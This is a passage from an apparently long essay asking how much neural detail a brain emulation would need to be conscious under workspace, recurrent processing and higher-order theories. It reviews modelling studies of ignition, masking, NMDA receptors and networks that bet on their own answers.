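| 8 of 116 excitatory | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 24 of 116 excitatory | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 40 or more of 116 excitatory | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| 2 of 28 inhibitory | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 12 of 28 inhibitory | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 24 of 28 inhibitory | 0.53 | 0.59 |

No single neuron seems to matter much, but the balance between excitation and inhibition does. After scattered damage to 24 of the 28 inhibitory neurons, making the remaining inhibitory connections 70% stronger raised the score to 0.73. The same treatment helped little after moderate or large losses of excitatory neurons.

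This network may not fully qualify as a workspace in the theory's sense. In Dehaene and Changeux's theory, long-range excitatory axons carry the broadcast, but this network's excitatory neurons connect only to others in the same column, and only inhibition crosses between columns. The network holds a digit by letting one column suppress the rest, and only one motor neuron receives the result. Achilli and colleagues warn against equating the task score with clinical measures of awareness. The lesion results are good evidence that sustained activity tolerates the loss of cells, but weaker evidence about broadcast.

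### Ignition without individual neurons

*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether a model needs individual neurons to produce ignition. It models 40 areas of the macaque cortex and represents each by three averaged populations, two excitatory and one inhibitory. Measurements from real monkeys set the strength of the connections between areas. The model is regional but fairly elaborate, since it also tracks how long different receptors stay active and adjusts each area's excitability to its number of dendritic spines.

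Klatzmann and colleagues gave their model's primary visual cortex a weak 50-millisecond input and counted the stimulus as detected if a particular prefrontal area was still firing above 15 spikes per second at the end of the trial. The visual cortex responded in proportion to the input and then returned to baseline, whether or not the model detected the stimulus. Firing in prefrontal and parietal areas rose to about 40 spikes per second after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there on detected trials, but fell back to 5 or below on missed trials. Because of random noise, the model could detect an input on one trial and miss an identical input on another.

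To find out why, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. The reduced model had a low stable state, a high stable state and an unstable point between them that acted as the threshold, like the rate of 20 in the example above. They had tuned the full model to give the prefrontal area two stable states, so they expected ignition there. The wiring, rather than the researchers, determined which other areas would join it. About 17 of the 40 areas did, mostly in the frontal and parietal regions that the theory predicts.

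A still simpler model can ignite too. Castro, El-Deredy and colleagues (*Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation*, 2020) used brain scans of five men to model the human cortex as 66 areas joined by 1,148 connections. Each area has a single average firing rate. They multiplied the strength of every connection by the same factor, G, and ran the model from both quiet and active starting points. Below G = 0.945, every area settled into low activity. Above 2.545, the network became highly active wherever it started. In between, the network stayed quiet if it started quiet, but an active start left some areas ignited, from 11 at the bottom of the range to 59 at the top. With the settings they used, an isolated area had only one stable state, so the network's two states came from the connections.

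Castro and colleagues then randomised the wiring in several ways, and every version still had a range of connection strengths with two stable states. The human wiring ignited with weaker connections than the randomised versions and recruited further areas more gradually. They never presented a stimulus, so "ignition" here means the ability to sustain high activity, not the detection of a stimulus. Ignition in this sense requires little detail, since a network that represents 66 brain areas by their average activity can have it even with scrambled connections.

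Averaged models still need some details about receptors. The cortex has two main receptors for excitatory signals, AMPA and NMDA. In Klatzmann and colleagues' model, the effect of AMPA receptors fades with a time constant of 2 milliseconds and that of NMDA receptors with one of 60. Depending on how the model distributed the two, a strong stimulus left no lasting activity, ignited the whole cortex, or ignited only the association areas, as in real monkeys. The realistic outcome required AMPA receptors for signals going up the cortical hierarchy and a larger share of NMDA receptors for signals coming back down. Within each area, NMDA receptors had to carry most but not all of the excitation. When they carried 20%, the frontal and parietal areas fired at an implausible 173 spikes per second. At 80%, these areas fired at 40 spikes per second, and at 100% the state of high activity disappeared.

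This balance led to a prediction that the share of NMDA receptors would fall from sensory to association areas, and measurements of macaque brain tissue confirmed it, with a correlation of −0.81. Drug experiments in monkeys also partly support a special role for NMDA receptors in feedback. But Klatzmann and colleagues write that refuting their receptor mechanism would not be enough to refute the workspace theory, because some other mechanism might produce ignition. A model can also get the balance right without representing any molecules, because it needs only two time constants and the proportions in which to mix them.

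*Laminar Specificity of the Auditory Perceptual Awareness Negativity*, a modelling study of activity in the auditory cortex, notes that workspace theory is not meant to describe single neurons or columns, and suggests that dendritic theories may explain how ignition happens. If they do, a workspace theorist could accept any substitute for dendrites that produces ignition under the same conditions.

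### What is there to broadcast?

Ignition matters to the theory because it is supposed to make a particular piece of information available to the rest of the brain. The regional models can make very little information available. Each area in Klatzmann and colleagues' model has two excitatory populations, which stand for two features, such as a stimulus on the left and a stimulus on the right. Once the prefrontal area has ignited, its activity no longer reflects how strong the stimulus was. It could convey at most which of the two features is present, and the published simulations only ever stimulated one of the two populations. The areas in Castro and colleagues' model can't distinguish even two features.

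Spikes alone do not solve the problem. Dehaene and Changeux's 960 neurons also distinguish only two stimuli, and the network in Achilli and colleagues' study distinguishes four. Chateau-Laurent reviewed earlier spiking models of the workspace and found that none linked neural activity in detail to what it represents, so they could not show how separate features combine into one percept. He built a model in which patterns across many spiking neurons stand for concepts. It can do tasks in which each step uses the result of the one before, and its response times follow the same pattern as people's. Since the earlier models also had spikes, the gain came from how the neurons represent information.

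Averaging is a problem because it discards information about which neurons are firing. Twenty neurons that are each either firing or silent can form about a million patterns, but the proportion that are firing can take only 21 values. If the difference between seeing one face and another lies in which neurons fire, an average over the whole region loses that difference. Workspace theory doesn't rule out dividing every region into thousands of small groups, but the result would no longer be a regional model in the usual sense.

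The specialised processors have the same difficulty. A broadcast is useful only if some system can act on it, and a language area modelled as three averages can't turn what it receives into a sentence. To emulate a particular person, the processors also need that person's vocabulary, skills and memories, which depend at least partly on connections between individual neurons. The processors may therefore need more detail than the workspace does.

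Global workspace theory may not require accurate spikes. Dehaene and Changeux state that oscillations have no computational role in their 2005 network, and that synchrony between distant areas is a by-product of strong activity. If the same is true of the brain, the firing rates of individual neurons would be enough to specify what is in the workspace, and spikes would be needed only to get those rates right, as with neuron C. On current evidence, point neurons with two kinds of excitatory receptor, a tendency to tire and an adjustable level of alertness look sufficient. But that evidence comes from networks that represent very little, and a workspace with realistic content might need more detail.

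### The small-network objection

If ignition were enough for consciousness, some very small systems would be conscious. The networks described above have 960 and 149 neurons, and the switch example produces ignition with a single variable.

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) compared 13 influential theories against a list of criteria, including whether a theory avoids implying that very small networks are conscious. They argue that a theory of consciousness must explain more than a single phenomenon. A network of six neurons can reproduce binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different image in each eye sees the two images alternately, but they point out that this network is a model of rivalry and not of consciousness. A workspace theorist has to explain why a network that reproduces ignition would be a model of consciousness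 and not only of ignition.

Naccache (2020), who has helped to develop the workspace theory since 2001, replied in *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories* that the theory can solve the problem. One way is to deny that ignition is enough. In Baars's theory, the workspace sends information to many different processors, each able to use it. Dehaene and Changeux's network has a workspace but almost no such processors. They say that the stimulus would reach many processors only in a more complete model, where ignition could spread to further areas. On this reading, their 960 neurons model part of the mechanism of conscious access but do not have conscious access.

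Doerig and colleagues anticipated replies of this kind. *Consciousness*, an article on electromagnetic theories, summarises their position as being that requirements such as greater size or complexity are arbitrary "curve-fitting" unless the theory itself predicts them. This is a fair criticism of any minimum number of neurons, since nobody has derived one from the theory, but it is less fair to the requirement for many capable processors, which was part of the theory from the beginning. Even so, the theory doesn't specify how many processors there must be or how capable, so the boundary remains vague.

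Too loose a definition of a workspace could also include things other than brains. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* argues that if a workspace is anything that pools information and distributes it widely, the bloodstream might qualify, because it carries hormones and other signals to cells throughout the body. So might the air in a room full of people talking. But both carry many messages at once, while the contents of Baars's workspace compete for very limited space. Requiring this competition excludes both, but each added requirement is something else an emulation has to reproduce.

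Other workspace theorists accept that a machine could be conscious. In a 2017 paper, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that consciousness results from particular computations that the brain's hardware carries out. According to the passages quoted in *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?*, a machine with the same abilities would know that it was seeing something, express confidence in what it saw and report it to others. It might even be subject to the same illusions as people. None of the small networks has anything close to these abilities, so Dehaene, Lau and Kouider can accept conscious machines without accepting conscious networks of 149 neurons. They claim that such a machine "would behave as though it were conscious", which is mainly a claim about access. Someone who thinks that experience involves more than access could agree and still doubt that the machine feels anything.

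In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a cautious reading of global workspace theory implies only that the complete broadcast network of a healthy adult human is sufficient for consciousness. A more ambitious reading extends the theory to any animal that shares the network's indispensable features, but he argues that there is no principled way to identify those features. Researchers would first need to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, which is what they hoped to learn from the theory. The same problem applies to emulations. A point-neuron model of a whole human brain could retain every feature that workspace theorists have named. A regional model loses most of the content and most of what the processors can do, and we can't yet tell from the theory whether what remains is enough.

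## Does recurrent processing theory require accurate feedback timing?

According to recurrent processing theory, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, people consciously see something once areas of their visual cortex exchange signals in loops, even if the information never reaches the systems for speech, memory and planning. Because the theory doesn't require a workspace, an emulation would need fewer capable processors than under global workspace theory. It would still need working loops, which in the brain operate within tens of milliseconds. Errors in their timing would probably change which brief stimuli an emulation saw, rather than whether it saw anything. How much else it would need depends on why loops matter, and Lamme has given more than one answer.

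### The feedforward sweep and the feedback after it

When an image reaches the eye, signals pass up through the visual areas of the cortex, beginning with the primary visual cortex (V1). Lamme writes in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that the signals spend only about 10 milliseconds at each level, and that within 100 to 150 milliseconds they have spread through the whole brain and prepared possible movements. Neurons in this feedforward sweep already respond selectively to colours, motion and even faces. Lamme argues that the sweep is unconscious however far it travels, because it also occurs in anaesthetised animals and in people who can't see the stimulus.

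From roughly 100 milliseconds after an image appears, higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within each area exchange signals sideways. These loops let the brain combine features, for example by working out which edges belong to an object and which to the background. The loops may later extend to the frontal and parietal areas, and the person can then report the object. Lamme arranges these four stages along two dimensions in his contribution to *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025).

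| | Activity mainly in visual areas | Activity reaches frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| One-way signals | Unconscious detection of features | Unconscious influence on action |
| Loops | Experience, possibly unreported | Experience that the person can report |

Workspace theorists put consciousness only in the bottom right cell, and Lamme puts it in both cells of the bottom row. In an experiment on inattention, people watched a stream of letters and reported any white vowels, while squares sometimes appeared in the background. Half of them said afterwards that they hadn't seen the squares, yet recordings of their brains showed feedback between visual areas. Workspace theorists would say that these people never consciously saw the squares, but Lamme thinks they may have seen them and forgotten. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008) objects that it is unclear how anyone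 could test his view if recurrence is the only evidence of an unreported experience.

### Evidence from masking

Visual signals take 55 to 70 milliseconds to reach V1, according to a review by Tapia and Beck (2014), *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*. In monkeys, the earliest activity there reflects simple properties such as line orientation. After about 100 milliseconds, V1 also distinguishes figure from background. A single V1 neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image, so it needs signals from elsewhere to make this distinction.

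In backward masking, a second image (the mask) closely follows the first (the target) and often hides it. Masking interferes with the later activity. In monkeys, the mask leaves V1's early response to the target almost unchanged but removes the late figure-ground signal. Similarly, when people saw the target, scalp recordings showed a first stage of activity up to 110 milliseconds, a second over the back of the head, and a third at 200 to 300 milliseconds. When a mask hid the target, only the first stage remained.

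Magnetic pulses to the back of the head also suppress vision, most reliably when delivered about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. If the signal takes 60 milliseconds to reach V1, the pulse interferes with processing there about 40 milliseconds after it begins. If researchers instead time the pulse to disrupt processing of the mask, people can often see the target again.

This evidence suggests that conscious vision depends on late activity, but late activity isn't always feedback from higher areas. Tapia and Beck note that neighbouring neurons can exchange signals before 100 milliseconds, and that the magnetic pulses may have some of their effects by interrupting the feedforward sweep. The evidence that loops are sufficient for consciousness is weaker than the evidence that they are necessary. Features of stimuli that people never see can continue to combine for hundreds of milliseconds,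 presumably through loops. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) also cites recurrent activity for invisible objects, and suggests that people may grasp the gist of a scene from the feedforward sweep alone. Tapia and Beck reply to the claim about gist that experiments with very brief images haven't ruled out fast feedback.

### Blocking NMDA receptors

Drugs can interfere with feedback more directly. *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing during perceptual integration* (Noorman, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises monkey studies in which blocking NMDA receptors in V1 disrupted the late figure-ground signal, while blocking AMPA receptors weakened the first sweep. This fits the arrangement of fast and slow receptors that Klatzmann and colleagues needed for realistic ignition in their regional model.

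Noorman and colleagues then tested whether NMDA receptors have the same role in people. They ran two randomised, double-blind studies with memantine, a drug that blocks these receptors and has few side effects. Each participant took 20 milligrams in one session and a placebo in another. Participants viewed versions of the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with missing wedges can make people see a triangle that isn't there.

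The researchers trained computer classifiers to detect three features of each stimulus from electrical activity at the scalp. They used differences in local contrast as a marker of the feedforward sweep, the alignment of line segments as a marker of sideways signals within an area, and the illusory triangle as a marker of feedback. In data recorded without the drug, the classifiers detected local contrast most accurately at 86 milliseconds, alignment at 242 milliseconds, and the triangle at 273 milliseconds.

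The first study had 29 participants, who looked for illusory triangles in two black targets among a rapid stream of red distractors. The researchers sometimes masked the second target, or showed it so soon after the first that people tended to miss it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, masking lowered the classifier's score for contrast by only 0.012, but lowered its score for the illusion by 0.123, to about chance. Lamme's theory would predict this if the illusion depends on feedback.

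Noorman and colleagues had expected memantine to weaken the feedback marker, but the drug made the illusion easier to decode. For the first target, this improvement lasted from 211 to 352 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the drug had no significant effect on the other two markers. For the second target, the improvement was significant only when the target was unmasked and came long enough after the first for people to attend to it.

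The second study repeated the test with 27 new participants, who judged a different feature in each block of trials. The classifiers peaked at about the same times as in the first study, at 86, 297 and 266 milliseconds. Memantine again improved decoding of the illusion, and the effect was again significant only when the illusion was unmasked and relevant to the task. This time the drug also slightly improved decoding of the aligned lines. It did not make people better or worse at detecting the features in either study.

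The improvement seems fairly reliable because it appeared in two separate groups, but its dependence on attention is much less certain. Neither study found a significant interaction between memantine and attention, and a drug effect that is significant in one condition but not in another may still be the same size in both. The second study did find a significant interaction between memantine and masking, but the masked illusion was so hard to decode that there was little for the drug to improve.

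Memantine may have strengthened the feedback marker by acting mainly on NMDA receptors outside the synapses of inhibitory cells, which might raise acetylcholine levels and make neural responses less variable. Noorman and colleagues call their explanations speculative. In earlier studies, ketamine, which also blocks NMDA receptors, impaired similar kinds of visual processing. In monkeys, one NMDA blocker raised V1's overall activity and another lowered it, but both impaired the figure-ground signal.

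An emulation that represented NMDA receptors with a single strength setting would probably respond incorrectly to memantine, because turning the setting down would weaken feedback. But it wouldn't need to respond correctly in order to see. If the receptors matter only because they act slowly, they are supporting detail, and a slow excitatory current could replace them.

### A race between feedback and the mask

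*A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) simulated V1 and the next visual area, V2. The two versions of the model had 39,424 and 99,792 spiking neurons, and each neuron had three or four compartments. A target appeared for 20 milliseconds, and a mask appeared 20 to 120 milliseconds after the target's onset. Silverstein counted the target as a candidate for conscious perception only if the whole pattern of activity representing it became established in both areas.

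Signals between V1 and V2 took 10 milliseconds in each direction. Including V2's response time, the shortest round trip took about 25 to 40 milliseconds. Feedback helped most if it returned before the mask began to suppress the target. The target survived more often in the 25 trials with feedback connections than in the 25 without, although it sometimes survived without them.

Suppose signals take 60 milliseconds to reach V1 and the round trip from V1 to V2 takes 30 (10 up, 10 in V2 and 10 back). Feedback about the target then arrives in V1 at 90 milliseconds. If the mask appears 50 milliseconds after the target, its signals reach V1 at 110 milliseconds, 20 milliseconds after the feedback. The table shows what happens when the delays change. All times are in milliseconds of real time after the target appears.

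| Change | Feedback reaches V1 | Mask reaches V1 | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 110 | Feedback |
| Emulation and images both run ten times slower | 900 | 1,100 | Feedback |
| Only the return from V2 slows, from 10 to 40 | 120 | 110 | Mask |
| Emulation runs ten times slower, images at normal speed | 900 | 650 | Mask |

Lamme's theory doesn't tie experience to a particular speed, so an emulation could run on a slow computer, provided that its surroundings slow down with it. Slowing everything equally preserves the order of events. But changing one delay relative to the others can make a visible target invisible. The permissible error depends on the margin by which feedback arrives in time. In this example, feedback could be almost 20 milliseconds late and still arrive in time. However, when Silverstein added just 3 milliseconds to the delay between certain inhibitory cells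 and the cells they inhibit, targets became more likely to survive early masks.

Most things people look at stay in view much longer than 20 milliseconds, and no mask follows them. V1 would still be active if feedback arrived 30 milliseconds late, so on Lamme's theory the emulation would presumably see the object slightly later. A much longer delay could be more serious, because V1 might stop responding before the feedback arrived. So accurate timing matters mainly for reproducing the original person's experiences, and moderate errors shouldn't remove experience altogether.

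Representing these delays takes little detail, since one number per connection is enough. Measuring them could be harder, because a wiring diagram shows how long an axon is but not directly how fast it conducts. Behavioural tests might not reveal a mistake, because an emulation could have realistic masking without realistic feedback. Silverstein describes an earlier model by Bugmann and Taylor, made of integrate-and-fire neurons, with no inhibitory cells and no feedback except within its highest level. Under some conditions it still reproduced a feature of human masking, in which a mask is most effective after a short gap.

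### Loops, perceptual organisation or synapses?

In 2006 Lamme suggested defining consciousness as recurrent processing. Taken literally, this definition would include a regional model, which has feedback between areas, and even two neurons that excite each other. Lamme later acknowledged this small-network objection. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, he wrote that the distinction between one-way and recurrent processing "already exists between two reciprocally connected neurons". In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme asks whether to accept that consciousness is extremely widespread or to look for a missing ingredient that would set a lower bound on which beings or devices have it.

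One candidate is the functions that the loops perform. In the 2025 paper, Lamme describes his theory as functionalist. He says that we need to explain how vision organises features into unified objects and goes beyond the information in the image, and that loops happen to perform these functions in most brains. A model with one average firing rate for the whole of V1 can't perform them, because it can't represent which parts of an image belong to a figure. It would need neurons, or at least small groups of them, that respond to particular features in particular places, and point neurons might be enough for this.

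Another candidate is learning. Lamme pointed out in 2006 that loops keep the neurons on both sides of a synapse active at the same time, which tends to strengthen the synapse. On his account, stimuli that produce recurrent processing change the brain, while those that produce only a feedforward sweep leave no lasting trace. If such change is part of experience, a network with fixed synapses, such as CerebroSim, would not be conscious however good its loops were, but a spiking network with a suitable learning rule could be. However, learning may only be a consequence of recurrent processing, in which case an emulation with fixed synapses could have experiences without learning from them.

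Lamme also suggested that NMDA receptors, which help synapses change, might help explain why loops produce experience. If the receptors themselves were part of what constitutes experience, an emulation would have to represent molecules, and even that might not be enough. But there is little reason to read Lamme as claiming this, because in his 2025 summary he says only that NMDA receptors may be involved in recurrent processing.

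| What experience depends on | Coarsest model that might qualify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback loop | Regional model | Two neurons would also qualify |
| Organising features into objects | Point neurons, or small groups with specific responses | Something other than loops might do the same work |
| Loops that change synapses | Point neurons with a learning rule | Learning may only follow from recurrent processing |
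| NMDA receptors themselves | Model of receptor molecules, if any software would do | No evidence that a substitute would fail |

The second reading seems the most plausible, because it explains why loops would matter for vision without implying that every pair of connected neurons is conscious. But it is incomplete, because the theory, as Kozuch states it in *A new low*, says local loops are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness if certain background conditions are met. An emulation that copied only the visual cortex might not meet them.

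### The unfolding argument

A network without loops could do everything that a network with loops does. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to argue against every theory that identifies consciousness with a pattern of causes, including Lamme's.

The four-unit chain described earlier is an unrolled version of the single-unit loop. It does the same calculation with a separate unit for each step, so no unit affects itself. A larger network can be unrolled the same way, with a new copy of every neuron for each step. Unrolling one second of a human brain's activity in one-millisecond steps would take 1,000 copies of its 86 billion neurons. Nobody would build this, but the argument only requires that it be possible. Doerig and colleagues also cite theorems showing that a large enough one-way network can approximate any input-output function to any desired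 accuracy.

Suppose two robots, one with feedback loops and one without, respond identically in every experiment. Both report seeing a figure when a person would, and neither reports it when a mask follows. If consciousness is recurrent processing, only the first robot is conscious. But any report that supports the theory when the first robot gives it counts against the theory when the second robot does. A defender of the theory can say that the second robot's reports don't reflect conscious experience, but Doerig and colleagues argue that only someone who already accepts the theory has reason to believe this. They conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

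They also argue that loops are not sufficient for consciousness. An earlier conference abstract by Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), also titled *The Unfolding Argument*, gives the knee-jerk reflex as an example of an unconscious loop. This point is weaker because the loop runs through the leg muscle, and Lamme could reasonably count only loops between neurons.

One reply is that the two networks are less alike than they seem. According to an abstract for a talk listed on the seminar site World Wide, the equivalence may hold only for static functions from input to output, not for patterns over time. Damage also affects the networks differently. With an input of 10, the single-unit loop and the four-unit chain both return 18.75. The loop's output falls to 0 if its only unit fails, but the chain still returns 17.5 if it loses only its first unit. Doerig and colleagues can answer part of this.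 They count spike trains as inputs and outputs, and an electrode or magnetic pulse as another input, so a larger one-way network could reproduce those responses too. But it would have to grow further for each kind of interference it was meant to match.

A more damaging reply is that the same reasoning would count against any theory that concerns what happens between input and output, since a one-way network could also match the behaviour of a brain with a global workspace. Doerig and colleagues also assume that researchers can't treat brain activity as evidence of consciousness before they know how the two are related. Lamme rejects that assumption. He would start with cases that nobody disputes, such as clearly visible objects and deeply masked ones, find the neural difference between them, and use it to settle the disputed cases. This method is reasonable for human brains but less persuasive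 for a robot with no loops, because the robot differs from people in so many other ways.

Because Lamme is a functionalist, he could also avoid the dilemma by accepting that the unrolled network may be conscious too. But loops would then be only the way brains happen to produce experience.

An ordinary emulation copies the brain's loops along with the rest of its wiring, so it doesn't need to unroll them. But its loops exist only as instructions to calculate each neuron's next value from earlier ones. A programmer could overwrite the old values at every step or save each step in a new part of the computer's memory. The values would be the same either way, but saving them would leave a record that looks just like an unrolled network. This choice makes no difference if experience depends on organising features into objects. If experience instead depends on a part acting back on itself, it matters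 whether that part is the simulated neuron, the memory that holds its value or the chip that does the arithmetic. Theorists who require physical causation would choose the hardware.

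## Do higher-order theories require more than a system that represents its own states?

Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious only when the system represents itself as being in that state. They therefore reject Lamme's view that activity within the visual cortex can be an experience by itself, and think that loops in the visual areas would be unconscious if nothing monitored them. Monitoring alone seems easy to include in an emulation, since a few hundred simple units can monitor a network and bet on whether its answers are right. Most versions of the theory also require the monitor to track how reliable the monitored states are, and a coarse model can leave out the differences in reliability that it would track.

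The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming uses the example of a red apple in his contribution to the 2025 paper by Mudrik and colleagues. The brain's representation of the apple is first-order because it is about the world. It can guide a hand to the apple without any experience of red. Experiencing red requires a metarepresentation, which is about the first-order representation.

### Four versions of the theory

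According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, people consciously see red when they have a thought, not consciously inferred, that they are seeing red. This higher-order thought is usually unconscious, so it doesn't need a further thought about it. On his view, what the experience is like depends entirely on the higher-order thought, which must therefore be as detailed as the experience.

The monitor has a different function in the other three versions. In Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, it distinguishes sensory activity that reflects the world from noise and imagination. Fleming's higher-order state space model has a first-order part that infers what is present, such as an apple or an orange, and a further layer that estimates how precise that inference is. Fleming and Lau both think the first-order state supplies the content of the experience, so their monitors can be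 simple. Cleeremans (2011) adds that a system has experiences only if it has learned about its own representations in a way that gives them value for the system.

| Version | What an emulation must contain | Where it needs most detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Higher-order thoughts as specific as the experience | The monitor |
| Lau | Sensory states, and a monitor that tells perception from noise and imagination | Sensory areas |
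| Fleming | A model of what is present, and a layer that estimates its precision | Sensory areas |
| Cleeremans | Strong, stable and distinctive states, a monitor shaped by learning, and something at stake for the system | Sensory areas, learning and motivation |

None of the four treats a particular kind of neural detail as part of what makes a state conscious. Fleming describes higher-order theories as functionalist and says that first-order and higher-order states differ in their computation rather than their anatomy. Spikes, receptors and cell types would then matter at most because they support that computation.

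Representing one's own states in the loosest sense is not enough. Kanai and Fujisawa object that every layer of an ordinary network represents the layer before it. Cleeremans agrees that this kind of redescription "probably does not cut it". He argues that whatever monitors the system's states must be outside the causal chain from stimulus to response, so that the system can use what it knows for something other than the task at hand.

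The learning condition is hard to apply to an emulation. An emulation of an adult would start with connections shaped by that adult's learning, but the program itself would have learned nothing. It would still meet the condition immediately if only the results of learning matter. If the system must have done the learning itself, a perfect copy would have no experiences when first switched on, and would presumably acquire them later without behaving any differently. It is more plausible that only the results matter, and this fits Cleeremans's own models, in which a monitor continues to work after its learning has stopped.

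### A network that bets on its own answers

GY is a patient with blindsight. Damage to his primary visual cortex left him blind in part of his visual field, but he can often say where a stimulus is in that part while denying that he sees it. In an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, he placed a high or low bet on each answer. Someone who knows when they are right should bet high on correct answers and low on wrong ones. When weak stimuli appeared in his blind field, GY often answered correctly, but his bets were a poor guide to which answers were correct.

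Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, modelled this with two connected networks:

1. The first network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. It learns to reproduce its input pattern at its output, and the most active output unit is its answer.
2. A comparator has one unit for each matching pair of input and output units, which calculates the difference between them. The connections to the comparator never change.
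3. Two betting units, one for high bets and one for low, learn how to weigh these differences.

If three input units have values of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 and the outputs are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the differences are small and the network should bet high. If the inputs are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 and the outputs are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the differences are larger and a low bet is safer. A later reimplementation, *MAPS* (2025), has 100 input units, 60 hidden units, 100 output units, 100 comparator units and two betting units, for a total of 362. It learns from 400 patterns. Half are only noise, and in the other half one unit is more active than the rest and serves as the stimulus.

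Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks, then tested them on familiar patterns (strong stimuli) and on the same patterns with more background noise (weak stimuli). They could have imitated blindsight by cutting the connections between the two networks, but that would have guaranteed the result.

| | GY, weak | Networks, weak | GY, strong | Networks, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 78.5% | 90% | 80% |
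| High bets | 18% | 31% | 74% | 55% |
| Good bets (high if right, low if wrong) | 32% | 48.5% | 80% | 66% |

With weak stimuli, the networks answered almost as well as before but made good bets on only about half the trials. Pasquali and colleagues treat this as performance without awareness.

The networks' bets still depended on whether their answers were right, however. With weak stimuli, the networks bet high on 37% of their correct answers and 9% of their wrong ones. With strong stimuli, the figures were 63% and 22.5%. These percentages can be used to calculate d′, signal detection theory's standard measure of how well someone separates two kinds of case. The monitor's d′ was 1.0 for weak stimuli and 1.1 for strong ones, so it separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well when the stimuli were weak, but bet high less often. GY bet high on 16% of his correct answers and 23% of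 his wrong ones when the stimuli were weak, so his bets contained no useful information.

In *Higher order thoughts in action*, Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) reached the same conclusion about the networks and acknowledged the mismatch with GY. They cited later studies that replaced the two bets with finer ratings and found that blindsight patients keep some sensitivity but are very cautious. If those studies are right, the model may describe blindsight better than the experiment it was built to match did.

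In a second simulation, the monitor learned to bet on random patterns. Pasquali and colleagues then froze its weights, reset the first network and trained it to recognise letter strings that followed an artificial grammar. After short training, the networks classified 72% of strings correctly and made good bets on 56%. After longer training, the figures were 98% and 65%. The monitor could therefore judge performance on a task it had not been trained on.

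Other models separate skill from self-monitoring more sharply. In *MAPS*, adding the second network to the simplest version raised betting accuracy from 50% to 86% but hardly changed accuracy on the task itself. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, gave artificial agents a self-model that summarised their internal activity and intended actions but received no direct input from the world. Removing it left their task performance largely intact, but they could no longer match their confidence to their accuracy. This result is less informative than it looks, because the loss was close to inevitable once Phua removed the self-model without reconnecting the agents' confidence output to anything else.

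Phua says that his system is not conscious, as do Pasquali and colleagues of theirs. Higher-order theorists therefore face a version of the small-network objection. Cleeremans can reply that nothing matters to these networks and that people, not the networks, decided what the networks would learn. Timmermans and colleagues also note that their networks respond in a single step and that the monitor can't influence the network it monitors. Rosenthal could deny that a bet is a thought about oneself. These replies all add requirements, but none obviously requires a more detailed model of the neuron.

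### What the monitor has to track

A small example shows how averaging could disable a monitor. Suppose a light appears on the left or the right, and a group of neurons signals its side with a single value, x. This value averages −1 when the light is on the left and +1 when it is on the right, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts it on every trial. The system answers "right" if x is positive and "left" if it is negative. The monitor bets high if x is above 1 or below −1.

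| Version of the model | Correct answers | High bets | Correct after a high bet | Correct after a low bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 84% | 52% | 96% | 72% |
| No noise | 100% | Same bet every time | No comparison possible | No comparison possible |
| No noise, random errors added to the answers | 84% | Same bet every time | No comparison possible | No comparison possible |
| Noise doubled, same monitor | 69% | 66% | 76% | 56% |

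In the second row, the modeller has replaced x with its average. The system never makes a mistake and x is always equally far from zero, so the monitor has no variation to detect. In the third row, the modeller notices that the emulation is too accurate and reverses 16% of its answers at random. Accuracy is now exactly right, but the monitor can't detect the mistakes because they happen after the point it observes. A test of accuracy alone would miss this problem, so Linssen and Koene's battery of tests would also need to compare the emulation's confidence with the person's, trial by trial. Fleming makes the related point that experiments on people should match performance before comparing experience.

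The last row shows why the monitor must track the amount of noise as well as the strength of the signal. When the noise doubles, x is more often far from zero, so a monitor that doesn't adjust bets high more often even though more of the answers are wrong. The odds that an answer is right are e raised to the power 2|x|/s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise. At the original threshold of 1, the odds are about 7 to 1. To keep those odds after the noise doubles, the monitor would have to raise its threshold to 4.

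A modeller can restore the noise without simulating individual neurons, by adding random variation of the right size to an averaged firing rate. Klatzmann and colleagues did this in the regional model that sometimes detected a stimulus and sometimes missed an identical one. The variation has to enter before the signal reaches the monitor.

A monitor may need more than one noisy number, though. Timmermans and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered questions about an artificial grammar no better than chance, yet judged better than chance whether their answers were right. This could not happen if answers and judgements depended on the same single signal. In Pasquali and colleagues' networks, the monitor receives the whole pattern of differences and not just their total, so it could in principle pick up information that the answer doesn't use. An emulation with one average per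 region would have no such pattern. But Timmermans and colleagues also cite a comparison of signal-detection models that favoured those in which the monitor reads the output of the first-order stage, so how much of the pattern a monitor needs is unsettled.

Cleeremans's requirement that representations be distinctive is harder for a regional model to meet, because once the model has averaged away the difference between two faces, no monitor could recover that difference.

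### Empty higher-order states

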